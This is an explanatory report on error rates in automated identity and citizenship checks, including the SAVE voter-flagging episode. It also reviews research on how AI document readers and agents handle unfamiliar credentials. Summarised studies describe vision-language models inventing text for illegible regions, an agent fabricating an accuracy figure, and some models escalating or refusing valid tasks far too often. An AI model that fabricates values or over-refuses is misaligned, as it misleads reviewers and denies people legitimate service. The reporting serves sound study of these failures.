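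The next tests will be harder for the software because the Department is extending its programme to documents made with AI (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Companies that tighten their checks in response will catch more of these documents, but they will also reject more genuine ones unless the software gets better at telling the two apart.

### Ten thousand applicants

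When an automated check has an error rate of 10 per cent, usually far more than 10 per cent of its rejections are mistakes, because almost everyone who applies is honest.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1 per cent of them, 100 people, present forgeries. If both of the agent's error rates are at the Department's limit of 10 per cent, it rejects 90 of the forgeries and 990 of the 9,900 genuine documents. The office therefore turns away 1,080 people, 92 per cent of whom have genuine documents.

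In general, if f is the share of documents that are forged, r the false reject rate and a the false accept rate, then

share of rejections that are genuine = r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + (1 − a)f].

The rates from the rally give very different results for the same 10,000 people. The press reports do not give exact rates for System 4, so the table uses 97 and 10 per cent.

| System | Genuine documents rejected | Forgeries rejected | Forgeries accepted | Share of rejections that are genuine |
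|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 990 | 90 | 10 | 92% |
| 4 | 9,603 | 90 | 10 | 99% |
| 5 | 59 | 86 | 14 | 41% |
| 6 | 312 | 99 | 1 | 76% |

Even with System 6, which Biometric Update calls the "unequivocal best performer", three in four of the people turned away would be honest. Compared with System 5, it stops about 13 more forgeries but refuses about 252 more genuine documents. That is worthwhile only if accepting a forgery does at least about 20 times as much harm as refusing a genuine document. In the earlier example the two harms were 2,000 and 400, a ratio of 5, so the office should prefer System 5 unless forgeries make up more than about 4 per cent of the documents.

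At the Department's limit, 990 wrongful refusals at 400 each cost 396,000, about twenty times the 20,000 cost of 10 accepted forgeries at 2,000 each. Applicants bear most of the cost of the refusals. An office that counted only its own losses, at the earlier figure of 30 per refusal, would put that cost at 29,700 and see the two problems as roughly equal in size.

People who favour rejection can object that a forgery rate of 1 per cent is too low for documents the agent doesn't know. Forgers may prefer obscure issuers, which would make forgeries more common among unfamiliar documents than among the rest. If 5 per cent of 10,000 documents were forged, and both error rates were still 10 per cent, the agent would reject 950 genuine documents and 450 forgeries, so 68 per cent of the rejections would be mistakes. If 10 per cent were forged, it would reject 900 of each. If 20 per cent were forged,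 it would reject 800 genuine documents and 1,800 forgeries, and most of its rejections would be right.

The objection is right about the share of forgeries, but software is also likely to reject more of the genuine documents when they are unfamiliar. In the stress test by Das and colleagues, models with thresholds strict enough to let through only 1 per cent of the forgeries rejected more than 70 per cent of the genuine documents. If an agent did the same with 10,000 unfamiliar documents, 5 per cent of them forged, it would reject about 6,650 genuine documents and 495 forgeries. Mistakes would make up 93 per cent of the rejections, slightly more than in the original calculation, even though the share of forgeries is five times as high.

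Very few published figures show what share of unfamiliar documents are forged. Laboratory tests can't show this, because the testers choose how many fakes to include (half, in the earlier DHS test). The closest figure is the Canadian result that Das and colleagues cite, in which about 1.3 per cent of the cards were fraudulent. That is a minimum, because the system may have missed some, and it comes from cards that are fairly well known. An office could estimate its own rate by picking, say, 200 documents at random from those its agent failed to parse and checking each one with its issuer.

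### How SAVE looks up citizenship

Outside the laboratory, a wrongful refusal usually comes to light only if somebody checks the refusals afterwards. That happened on a large scale with American voters in 2025 and 2026. The system involved, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), looks up records and does not read passports or certificates, so its error rate does not show how well software recognises such documents. But its users, like an office whose software cannot parse a credential, had to decide what to do about people whose status the system could not confirm.

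Agencies began using SAVE about 40 years ago to check noncitizens' immigration status before granting public benefits. Election officials had little use for it because they needed a voter's immigration number, which nobody collects at registration, and had to pay for searches one at a time. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data, and DHS had 30 days to rebuild SAVE. An official at USCIS, the part of DHS that runs it, later said on a call that his team had tested the new version and put it into use in two weeks.

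The main addition was confidential data from the Social Security Administration, which covers most Americans. Emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune show how the lookup works. A state uploads its voter list with full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE first checks the citizenship listed in each person's Social Security record. If that record lists the person as a noncitizen, DHS searches its other databases for a more recent record. If the search doesn't find or match the right record, the voter stays on the list of potential noncitizens.

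Suppose a woman moves to the United States in 2009, gets a Social Security number to work, and becomes a citizen in 2019. Her Social Security record correctly listed her as a noncitizen in 2009 and may never have been updated. The best proof of her citizenship is in the Department's files, but searching them requires her immigration number, which the state doesn't have and SAVE can't always find. Citizens born in the United States have no earlier status for a record to show, so the mistakes fell mainly on naturalised citizens, even though nothing in the program singled them out.

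Some of these errors were fixable. SAVE flagged a voter in October 2025 but showed the same voter as a citizen in a later search, though the voter's citizenship had not changed. When an official in Missouri asked why, USCIS explained that DHS had gained access to passport data since the first search.

### What the counties found

Texas ran its entire roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 of them had been identified as potential noncitizens. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without first checking them against the records of the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences and keeps copies of the proof of citizenship people show it.

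Several counties asked that department themselves. Potter County confirmed that three of its nine flagged voters had proof of citizenship on file. Travis County, which includes Austin, learned that 11 of its 97 did. In Duval County all three flagged voters were citizens, and in Moore County six of 11 were. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected data from 97 counties that had checked licence records or written to voters, and found that more than 5 per cent of the flagged voters turned out to be citizens. They counted at least 87 such voters in 29 counties.

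That 5 per cent is a minimum, because it includes only people whose citizenship somebody had confirmed. In Denton County, staff got clear answers for 26 of 84 flagged voters. Twelve were citizens, and 14 had marked on their own registration forms that they were not, so election workers had registered them by mistake. Depending on how many of the other 58 were citizens, SAVE was wrong about anywhere from 14 to 83 per cent of the county's flagged voters. The unresolved E-Verify mismatches leave the same kind of gap. The county's elections administrator suspected that most of the 84 were citizens, but had removed everyone who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed.

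Later counts found a higher share of citizens among the people flagged. Travis County officials now say that at least 10 per cent of the 97 people flagged there are citizens, and probably as much as 21 per cent, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). A report published on 7 December 2026 found that 22 per cent of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) and Stella's *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (2026).

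Missouri used SAVE to check only about 6,000 voters, all of whom officials already had some reason to doubt. SAVE identified more than 1,200 of them as noncitizens in seven of the state's ten most populous counties. The state told counties to block these people from voting while it checked the results. In Boone County, the second person on the list was a man whom one of the clerk's staff had helped register to vote at his naturalisation ceremony. The election board in the city of St Louis left its voters' status unchanged on the advice of its lawyer. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state's House of Representatives that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

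In January 2026 Missouri sent out revised lists and told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33. St Louis County's fell from 691 to 133, so about four in five of the people there whom the state had wanted to stop from voting came off the list.

The government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). If 22 per cent of those flagged were citizens, SAVE wrongly flagged about 6,300 people, or roughly 1 in every 10,000 voters it checked. SAVE could then be described as 99.99 per cent accurate, even though more than one flag in five would be a mistake. This happens for the same reason as in the example of the 10,000 applicants. Noncitizens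 are so rare on voter rolls that a very small error rate among citizens produces a large share of the flags. Since most citizens on the rolls were born in the country, the error rate among naturalised citizens must be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

SAVE also found real errors, such as those involving the 14 people in Denton County. Christina Adkins, the Texas elections director, said that most of its data agreed with the licence records. Votebeat and The Texas Tribune report that Jane Nelson, then the secretary of state, questioned SAVE's accuracy in an April 2026 letter to USCIS but also called it "a critically important data set". The counties' results support using SAVE to decide whom to investigate, but not taking away a person's vote because of a flag alone.

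### What flagged voters had to do

In Texas, a flagged voter might receive a letter from the county asking for documentary proof of citizenship. Voters who didn't reply within 30 days could lose their registration, but they could restore it immediately by showing proof at an elections office or polling place, according to Votebeat and The Texas Tribune. Counties handled flagged voters differently because the state gave them little guidance. Some sent letters immediately, some waited for instructions, and some declined to remove people who hadn't answered. One clerk in East Texas gave voters "many chances", partly to avoid looking stupid.

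Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and had been a citizen for years, sent Denton County her proof and stayed on the roll. Another citizen might have been abroad that month, moved, or lost a naturalisation certificate, which takes time and money to replace. The county would have treated that person's silence the same way as a noncitizen's.

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division in charge of SAVE, said that the people it flags as noncitizens also go to DHS for possible criminal investigation, since falsely claiming citizenship to register to vote is a crime. An outdated record could therefore put a citizen under suspicion of a crime, so a mistake could harm the voter much more than the agencies.

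Broderick also said that if SAVE can verify someone's citizenship, the matter is closed, and if it can't, the state has to work out what to do. On that account, a flag means that SAVE has not reached an answer and a person must decide the case. Missouri suspended voters before anyone had decided, and Texas treated 30 days without a reply as enough to settle the case. Both states treated "not verified" much as a careless office treats a document from an unlisted issuer.

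Texas could have found many of the mistakes without writing to any voters. In May 2026 the secretary of state's office finally asked the Department of Public Safety to compare all 2,724 names with its records. The department received the request on 4 May and finished about six weeks later, on 16 June. In August the state told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship those records confirmed, without requiring anything from the voters themselves. Voting rights groups and some voters had sued in March, arguing that the state should have made this comparison before it sent out the names. Their argument seems hard to answer, since the records belonged to another office of the same government and no election required an answer within six weeks of the first search.

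### The court rulings

The courts dealt mainly with privacy and legal authority, and less with how often SAVE is wrong. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, of the federal district court in Washington, blocked the expanded version, finding that pooling and disclosing the Social Security data violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how federal agencies make decisions. In July another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement with those states.

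An appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Sooknanan's order. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) dates that ruling to 4 September. On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended the order in an unsigned opinion, with three justices dissenting. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but allows them to investigate individual cases. The majority reasoned that the lower court's order stopped the government from helping with those investigations.

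Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had considered the harm of losing the system but not the harm of letting it run, which includes the false rejects in the earlier arithmetic. The district court had pointed to the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalised citizens or make them prove their citizenship before voting.

The decision is temporary. Under the order in *No. 26A308*, the suspension ends automatically if the Supreme Court later declines to hear the case. PBS News expected the decision to have little effect on the November elections because of the 90-day rule. None of the rulings stopped states from continuing to investigate people SAVE had already flagged.

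### Valid papers that did not fit

The newcomer's problem differs from that of the naturalised voters because her record is accurate but doesn't fit the fields of the system that has to hold it. Lookups can fail for the same reason. In a brief for a related case about lists of citizens, the Asian Law Caucus (2026) argues that voters whose names fall outside common naming conventions risk exclusion because databases fail to match them. If a woman's only name is in the surname field of one record and the given-name field of another, the records may appear to belong to two people, or a search may not find her at all.

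In November 2022, Air India and its budget airline told travel agents that the United Arab Emirates would no longer admit visitors whose passports showed a single name, and that anyone who flew there with such a passport would be considered inadmissible. The rule did not apply to people who already had residence permits. ICAO's passport standard allows single names, so the passports were valid and the fault lay in the new requirement.

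Within days, the Emirates partly fixed the problem by agreeing to accept a passport with one name if a father's name or family name appeared on its second page. This helped many Indians, because their passports list the holder's parents away from the main page. Travellers whose passports had no second name anywhere still had to change them or stay at home. Travellers bore nearly all the burden. Airlines generally have to fly inadmissible passengers back, so they had good reason to refuse doubtful cases at check-in.

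A year earlier, Britain and India had a dispute over vaccination certificates. Under British travel rules that took effect on 4 October 2021, people with certificates from listed countries could skip quarantine. India was not on the list. Most vaccinated Indians had received Covishield, the AstraZeneca vaccine made in India. Britain soon confirmed that it accepted this vaccine, but it still didn't accept the Indian certificate, partly because the certificate gave the holder's age instead of the full date of birth that British officials wanted.

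India changed its vaccination platform so that travellers could get a certificate with the full date, and also imposed a matching quarantine on arrivals from Britain. Britain recognised Indian certificates from 11 October, and India then dropped its own measure. Until then, vaccinated travellers in both directions had to pay for extra tests and spend ten days in quarantine. The episode ended quickly because a large government acted on their behalf and could change the document. The newcomer's registry can't add the missing day and month to hers, because nobody recorded them in 1968.

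Britain's move from residence cards to eVisas, which are online records of a person's immigration status, caused a different kind of problem. Many of the old cards had an expiry date of 31 December 2024, although the holder's permission to stay lasted longer. People without a working online account still had permission to live in Britain but could have trouble proving it at a foreign airport. If an airline turned them away, they could lose the fare and perhaps several days' work.

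The Home Office responded by letting airlines keep accepting recently expired cards, first until 31 March 2025 and then until 1 June. Like the extensions of the Salvadoran work permits, this provisional acceptance of a whole class of documents helped only if the person or program checking them knew that the printed date no longer counted.

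## Whether software notices an unfamiliar document

An office can apply a special rule to unfamiliar documents only if its software can identify them. If the software files a newcomer's certificate under a listed registry, the office's rule for unlisted registries won't be applied, whether that rule is to reject, accept, escalate or investigate. The software will instead run the checks meant for a different document, and the certificate may fail them and be treated as a suspected forgery.

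Even if the software gets the registry right, it may add a day and a month to the birth year, or fill both name fields even though she has only one name. These mistakes have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### A vote that always names a class

The study by Eberhardinger and colleagues is the closest test of whether software can recognise rare identity documents. They took 6,852 documents from their police collection, covering 137 countries and 65 document types, all captured by officials with the same kind of scanner. Their method takes a vote among the five pictures most similar to a document, and measures similarity with DINOv2, a neural network that learns from unlabelled images.

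The researchers tested this under four conditions. In the regular test, the reference collection held other documents of the same type from the same country. In the second, it held documents of that type and documents from that country, but none that were both. For a Kenyan passport, it might hold Kenyan driving licences and French passports but no Kenyan passports. In the third, it held only one document from the country, and in the fourth, only one of the type. The table gives average accuracy for the "Large" version of the network, with the range across three random splits of the data.

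| Reference collection | Type correct | Country correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same type and country | 88% (82–95) | 80% (71–86) |
| Combination never seen | 61% (30–81) | 29% (9–49) |
| Country seen once | 85% (82–88) | 49% (37–57) |
| Type seen once | 25% (10–41) | 76% (74–79) |

When the combination was new, the software named the right country less than a third of the time. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest that a document's type shows in its overall layout, while its country often shows only in details such as a flag or a few words. The low figure for types seen once is partly due to the vote, since a single reference document can supply only a few of the nearest pictures, while a common type can supply thousands. The largest version of the network, with 1.1 billion parameters, did worse than the smallest, with 21 million.

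Country accuracy on new combinations varied widely, from 9 per cent in one split to 49 per cent in another, depending on which documents the researchers had held back. Even the regular test used only about 23 documents per split. An office can therefore expect a large drop in accuracy, but it can't assume the rate for its own applicants will be 29 per cent.

In all four tests, the right answer was available because the reference collection contained the type and the country. The newcomer's registry, however, is not in the agent's collection. If three of the five closest certificates come from a neighbouring district and two from elsewhere, the vote returns the neighbouring district. This happens even if all five are poor matches, because a majority vote ignores how closely each certificate matches.

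A developer could add a rule that declines to answer when the nearest neighbour is too far away. In a small case study on document images in *COMBOOD* (2026), a detector of this kind got 79 of 500 wrong, while the paper's own method got 39 wrong. Eberhardinger and colleagues did not test such a rule, so we don't know how well it would work on the passports and licences they used.

Their study also does not measure forgery detection. The collection includes some forgeries, but labeling a forged Syrian passport as a Syrian passport counts as correct. *IDNet* (2024), a benchmark of 20 document types, found that fraud detectors trained on one type did worse on types they had not seen.

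### Confidence in the wrong category

Most classifiers also produce a confidence score, and a developer might hope that the score will be low for an unfamiliar document. Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, tested this with classifiers that had learned 16 categories of office document, such as letters and invoices, from scans released in lawsuits against American tobacco companies. They collected 1,002 mostly newer pages in the same categories and 3,415 pages that belonged to none of them, including court filings and sheet music.

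The usual confidence score comes from a function called softmax. The classifier gives each category i a number z_i, and softmax turns it into a share:

share of category i = e^(z_i) / [e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)].

Suppose there are only three categories, and a page gets 5 for "letter", 1 for "invoice" and 0 for "form". The share for "letter" is then 97.6 per cent. If an unfamiliar page fits every category much worse and gets 1, −3 and −4, the share for "letter" is still 97.6 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. The researchers therefore also tried an "energy" score, the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, which drops from about 5 to about 1 in this example.

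They measured how often a randomly chosen page from a known category scored higher than one from an unknown category. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The result was 84 to 92 per cent when the known pages were old tobacco scans, depending on the classifier and the score. It was only 55 to 75 per cent when the known pages were the newer ones, and the energy score was not reliably better than softmax. The second comparison is closer to an office's situation, since the familiar documents that arrive next year won't look exactly like the ones in the training set.

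Larson and Leach (2026) offer an explanation in a follow-up paper, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. Classifiers that used only the image had learned what old scans look like, so they were confident about anything that resembled one. Those that used the text did better on the newer pages, at 83 to 87 per cent. SigLIP 2, a general image model not trained on the tobacco papers, reached 92 per cent with the softmax score. The researchers also found that about a tenth of the labels in the original collection were wrong. After they corrected the labels and retrained, the best system reached 95 per cent.

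With the corrected labels, classifiers' average confidence on unknown pages rose in all nine pairs that Larson and Leach compared. The gap between confidence on known and unknown pages usually widened only because confidence on known pages rose more.

These percentages also make the classifiers look more useful than they are in practice. Larson and Leach set a threshold for each of 13 classifiers trained on the original labels, so that it accepted 95 per cent of the newer pages from known categories. The best of the 13 still accepted 59.5 per cent of the pages from outside those categories. If an office's agent did equally well on 950 certificates from listed registries and 50 from unlisted ones, it would flag about 48 of the familiar certificates and 20 of the unfamiliar ones, and accept the other 30 unfamiliar ones as familiar.

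An unfamiliar certificate may well be harder to notice than sheet music, which looks nothing like an invoice. A certificate from an unlisted registry may differ from a listed registry's only in the name at the top. But the software can do an easier check by looking that name up in the list. This needs no confidence score, provided the software reads the name as the registrar wrote it.

### Text that isn't on the page

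Many agents now read documents with vision-language models, which generate likely text from an image and so can fill a gap with something plausible. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran such models on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. If a model accepted free-form instructions, they told it not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable text as illegible. On a region with no readable text, most models still produced words, and these differed from model to model.

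Some models also added people to lists of names, or swapped one person or country for another where the print was clear. Average accuracy doesn't show these errors. The best model, Qwen 3.6, got only 1.7 per cent of characters wrong on the median page, but a single substitution could still affect the newcomer's case. If a model replaced her registry's name with a better-known one, the lookup would succeed and the office would never learn that her registry was unlisted.

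Unusual spellings and scripts add to the risk. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic print. All five vision-language models they tested departed further from the displayed text than two traditional text-recognition systems. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) counted complete failures, such as refusals or output in the wrong script. Almost every model failed on at most 4 of 2,000 English documents, but one small model, Gemma4-E2B, failed on 29.6 per cent of the Chinese documents (444). The study excludes failed documents from its accuracy scores. An office that sees only a vendor's accuracy figure should ask whether the vendor also excludes them.

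Software may also guess when a document is damaged. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark with 400 test questions about blurred or partly covered identity cards, receipts and other papers. The researchers made the identity cards by generating templates with GPT-4o, adding fictional details and then damaging the parts that contained the answers. A model should copy every character that a person could still read and leave a blank for the rest.

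They then trained a small version of the model Qwen2.5-VL to do this. It first learned from worked examples that reason about which characters are visible. After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The program compares each answer with the correct text as follows:

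similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed / length of the longer text).

Suppose a stain completely hides the last digit of 1968. The correct output is "196" and a blank, which scores 1. An answer of "1968" scores 0.75, even though 8 is the right digit, because one of its four characters needs an edit. The full reward combines separate scores for clear characters, unclear characters and the final text. When the researchers rewarded only the clear characters, the model's score on unclear ones fell from 61 to 44 out of 100.

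| Model | Identity cards | All documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 35 |
| Trained model, examples only | 48 | 52 |
| Trained model, with reinforcement learning | 54 | 58 |

The gain over untrained Qwen is hard to judge because He and colleagues report identical scores for its smallest and largest versions, and one of those rows is probably a mistake. The models they compared date from 2024 and 2025. The result shows that training can reduce guessing about damaged text, but a score of 54 out of 100 on identity cards is still far too low for an office to rely on.

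### A birth date nobody wrote down

The newcomer's certificate is intact but never included a day or month, so an agent has to recognise that the question has no full answer. In *Beyond Blind Compliance*, Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 15 models 1,600 tasks that could not be done as asked, for instance because the text was covered, the item did not exist or necessary information was missing. Without a warning, GPT-5 objected to 15 per cent of them, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to 50 per cent. When the instructions told GPT-5 to check first whether the task was possible, it objected to 84 per cent. Such instructions often made models refuse more of the valid tasks too.

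An agent told only to "extract the date of birth" has no warning that the document is unfamiliar, and the page may contain other dates it could use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on fields such as the payee, amount and date of a cheque. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly every correct date, 304 of them, but also returned 686 wrong ones because it picked up other strings that looked like dates. A birth certificate also has several dates. If a registrar signed the newcomer's copy on 14 March, an agent might combine that with her birth year and register her as born on 14 March 1968. Checking that each part of the date appears on the page would not catch this error, because the day, month and year are all there.

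Some reading errors can be detected from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of two vision-language models while the models answered questions about text in images and videos. For each layer, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the answer was right. The probes from the five best layers then voted on whether the model should answer or abstain. The best single layers were usually in the middle of the network, not near the output.

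With Qwen2.5-VL, the probes made the right decision in 75.0 per cent of cases, against 72.2 per cent for the best existing method. With Gemma 3, the figures were 72.7 and 71.4 per cent. The paper's headline gain of 7.6 per cent is larger than these averages suggest. Telling Qwen to answer "I don't know" when uncertain led to the right decision in only 42.7 per cent of cases, because it hardly ever gave that answer.

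The probes were less accurate on new material. Those trained on questions about charts, maps and web pages were right 76 per cent of the time on similar questions and 54 per cent on the other three collections. Training on the most varied collection raised accuracy on the other collections to 67 per cent. An office would therefore want to train its probes on documents like the ones it receives, including foreign ones, of which it may have few.

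Even an excellent probe would not detect an unlisted registry. Yao and colleagues trained their probes to find wrong answers to questions about an image. If the model reads the registry's name correctly, there is no error to find, and the probe's confidence score should be high. A probe might help with an invented day of birth, because nothing in the image supports that answer. In one test, the probes did generalize to questions about text that did not exist.

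### One name in two required fields

The newcomer's single name can cause trouble even if the software reads the certificate correctly. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data into a schema, distinguishes a field the model left out from one it explicitly recorded as empty. Leaving out a value that is in the document counts as an omission, and supplying one that isn't counts as a hallucination. Under this scheme, the newcomer's given name should be recorded as empty, but a schema that requires the field may not allow that.

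Another test, *SO-Bench* (2025), instructs models that can't extract a required piece of text to use the schema's default value if there is one, and otherwise to enter "#". If the schema forbids that character, they should use the shortest permitted alternative, such as "A". They may record the field as empty only if the schema explicitly allows this. If the field takes values from a fixed list, they should choose the first.

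In the city's form, these rules could give the newcomer the first name "A". Worse, if the issuer field were a required list with no "other" option, they would assign her certificate to the first registry on the list. The model would have followed its instructions, so better reading or a better confidence score wouldn't prevent the error. A clerk might notice "#" in a name field, but a real registry in the issuer field would look like any other entry.

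The city can prevent this by changing the form to make the given name optional, accept a birth year on its own, and include "not listed" among the issuers, with a box for the name as printed. The agent should also record the label beside each date, so that a reviewer can see whether the date came from "born" or "issued". These changes cost little compared with training a model, but they don't stop a model from misreading the registry's name.

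### The missing test

None of these studies measures how often software reports a genuine credential as unfamiliar when it has never seen the issuer. Eberhardinger and colleagues used real documents, but gave the software no way to answer "unknown". Larson and colleagues tested whether scores could separate out unknown documents, but only with office papers. The cards in KIE-HVQA are synthetic, and the two American government tests used familiar state IDs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification* (2024) reports that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have had little testing on documents of any kind, and attributes this to a shortage of good public collections.

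Most research on identity cards from new countries doesn't test whether software notices that a card is unfamiliar. The survey by Das and colleagues summarises an experiment by other researchers in which a detector adapted to a new country's cards with examples from as few as five people. The detector judges whether someone has presented a real card or a copy, but doesn't report when a card comes from a new country.

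A useful test would mix genuine documents from listed and unlisted issuers with forgeries of both. Testers would count how many of the genuine documents from unlisted issuers the software reported as unfamiliar, how many it assigned to a listed issuer and how many it called forged. They would also count the familiar documents it reported as unfamiliar, since software could otherwise get a perfect score by calling everything unfamiliar. Some documents should show a single name or only a birth year, so that testers could count the values the software invented.

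Such a collection would be hard to publish because genuine identity documents contain personal data, but an office can run a rough version of the test on its own archive. The office removes one registry at a time from the agent's list and reference collection, submits a genuine certificate from that registry, and records whether the agent reports the registry as unlisted. If the agent did so for all of 60 randomly chosen registries, the office could be about 95 per cent confident that the agent misses fewer than 5 per cent of registries like these. The test would probably overstate how reliably the agent detects the newcomer's registry, because listed registries tend to be the ones whose certificates the office sees most often and whose names appear most often in the model's training data.

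## Whether agents hand over at the right moment

An agent whose software reports the newcomer's registry as unlisted might refer her to a reviewer, refuse her, or make up a day of birth and carry on. Researchers have tested how agents handle this kind of doubt in loan decisions, database queries, software repairs and benefit claims, but the published tests don't seem to cover identity documents.

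### Eight models and a loan application

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose formula compares the cost of escalating with the expected cost of an error, also measured when existing models escalate. They gave eight models from four families decisions that people had already made: whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. They used a fifth set, on whom a self-driving car should save, as a side check.

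Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and predicted what the person had decided. The prompt usually included a hint about how predictable such cases are, for instance that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose to act on it or escalate. Because the hint stated an accuracy, the researchers could compare how readily a model escalated at 60 per cent accuracy and at 90 per cent, regardless of its own estimate of its ability.

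Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50 per cent, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 56% (9B), 81% (397B) |
| GPT-5 | 91% (nano), 53% (mini) |
| Llama | 92% (4 Maverick), over 100% (3.3 70B) |
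| Mistral | 85% (Small 24B), over 100% (Mixtral 8x7B) |

The two highest thresholds exceed 100 per cent, the maximum possible accuracy, because they are extrapolated from a straight line. Suppose a model escalates 90 per cent of cases when the stated accuracy is 60 per cent, and 70 per cent of cases when it is 90 per cent. The line falls 20 points for every 30 points of accuracy, so it would reach 50 per cent only at an accuracy of 120 per cent. On this line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if the hint said its prediction was certain to be right.

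Size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5 mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 nano. If an error is four times as bad as a referral, acting on a prediction that is 60 per cent accurate does 1.6 times as much expected harm as escalating, yet GPT-5 mini would tend to act. An office that moved from nano to mini expecting a better version of the same agent would get one that takes much more risk.

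The researchers estimated a model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the hint. If a model escalates 30 per cent of cases both without a hint and with a hint of 85 per cent, they infer that its estimate of its own accuracy is 85 per cent. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66 per cent). The inference is indirect, because the lack of a hint might itself make a model escalate more often.

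Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5 mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 per cent, close to the true 78, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. Newer models may still have this problem. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but that they have not improved consistently across benchmarks at telling which tasks they will solve. For an office deciding which certificates to refer, that ability matters more than calibration.

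### An accuracy the model made up

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below 75 per cent and acted when it was above.

| Condition | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
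| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen because, although its predictions improved, it escalated less. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, but gains of 17 and 22 points are large. An office has little reason not to state its costs, since it can do so in one sentence.

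Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked even better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is more than 1. With 91 per cent accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model acts. The trained model made every decision correctly in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3 per cent in the other. It was also right every time on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

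Once the hint supplies the accuracy, though, the task is a single multiplication. Without the hint, correct decisions fell to about 84 per cent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent.

Even 84 per cent overstates the model's performance, because it is an average over six cost ratios from 2 to 50, and at most of them the exact accuracy hardly matters. If an error costs 20 times as much as a referral, the threshold is 95 per cent, and the model escalates whether it makes up an accuracy of 75 or 85 per cent. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75 per cent, which is at the edge of the made-up range, and only 48 to 68 per cent of the model's decisions were correct.

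The newcomer's certificate comes with no hint about how often certificates from her registry are genuine, so an agent trained this way might make up a figure, such as 80 per cent. In the running example, where accepting a forgery counts as 50 times as bad as a referral, the agent would still correctly send her certificate to a reviewer. But her file would now contain a percentage that nobody had measured, and the reviewer might take it for a finding. For a parking permit, where an error might be only four times as bad as a referral, the invented figure would lead the agent to accept the certificate without review.

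The office can supply the missing hint from its own records. If it has none, it should tell the agent to escalate without giving a percentage.

### Asking about the right gap

Escalating is only useful if the agent asks about the right thing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 tasks, half software repairs and half SQL database queries. They took tasks that strong models could already solve and added three to five gaps to each, 1,131 in all. About 42 per cent of the gaps are missing information, 36 per cent are ambiguous requests and 22 per cent are contradictions. For example, one query concerns "overcrowded" schools, but the database does not define overcrowding.

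The agent can use a tool called ask_human, in which a language model plays a knowledgeable colleague. If a question targets one of the planted gaps, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5 per cent of the time without the tool, so guessing rarely works.

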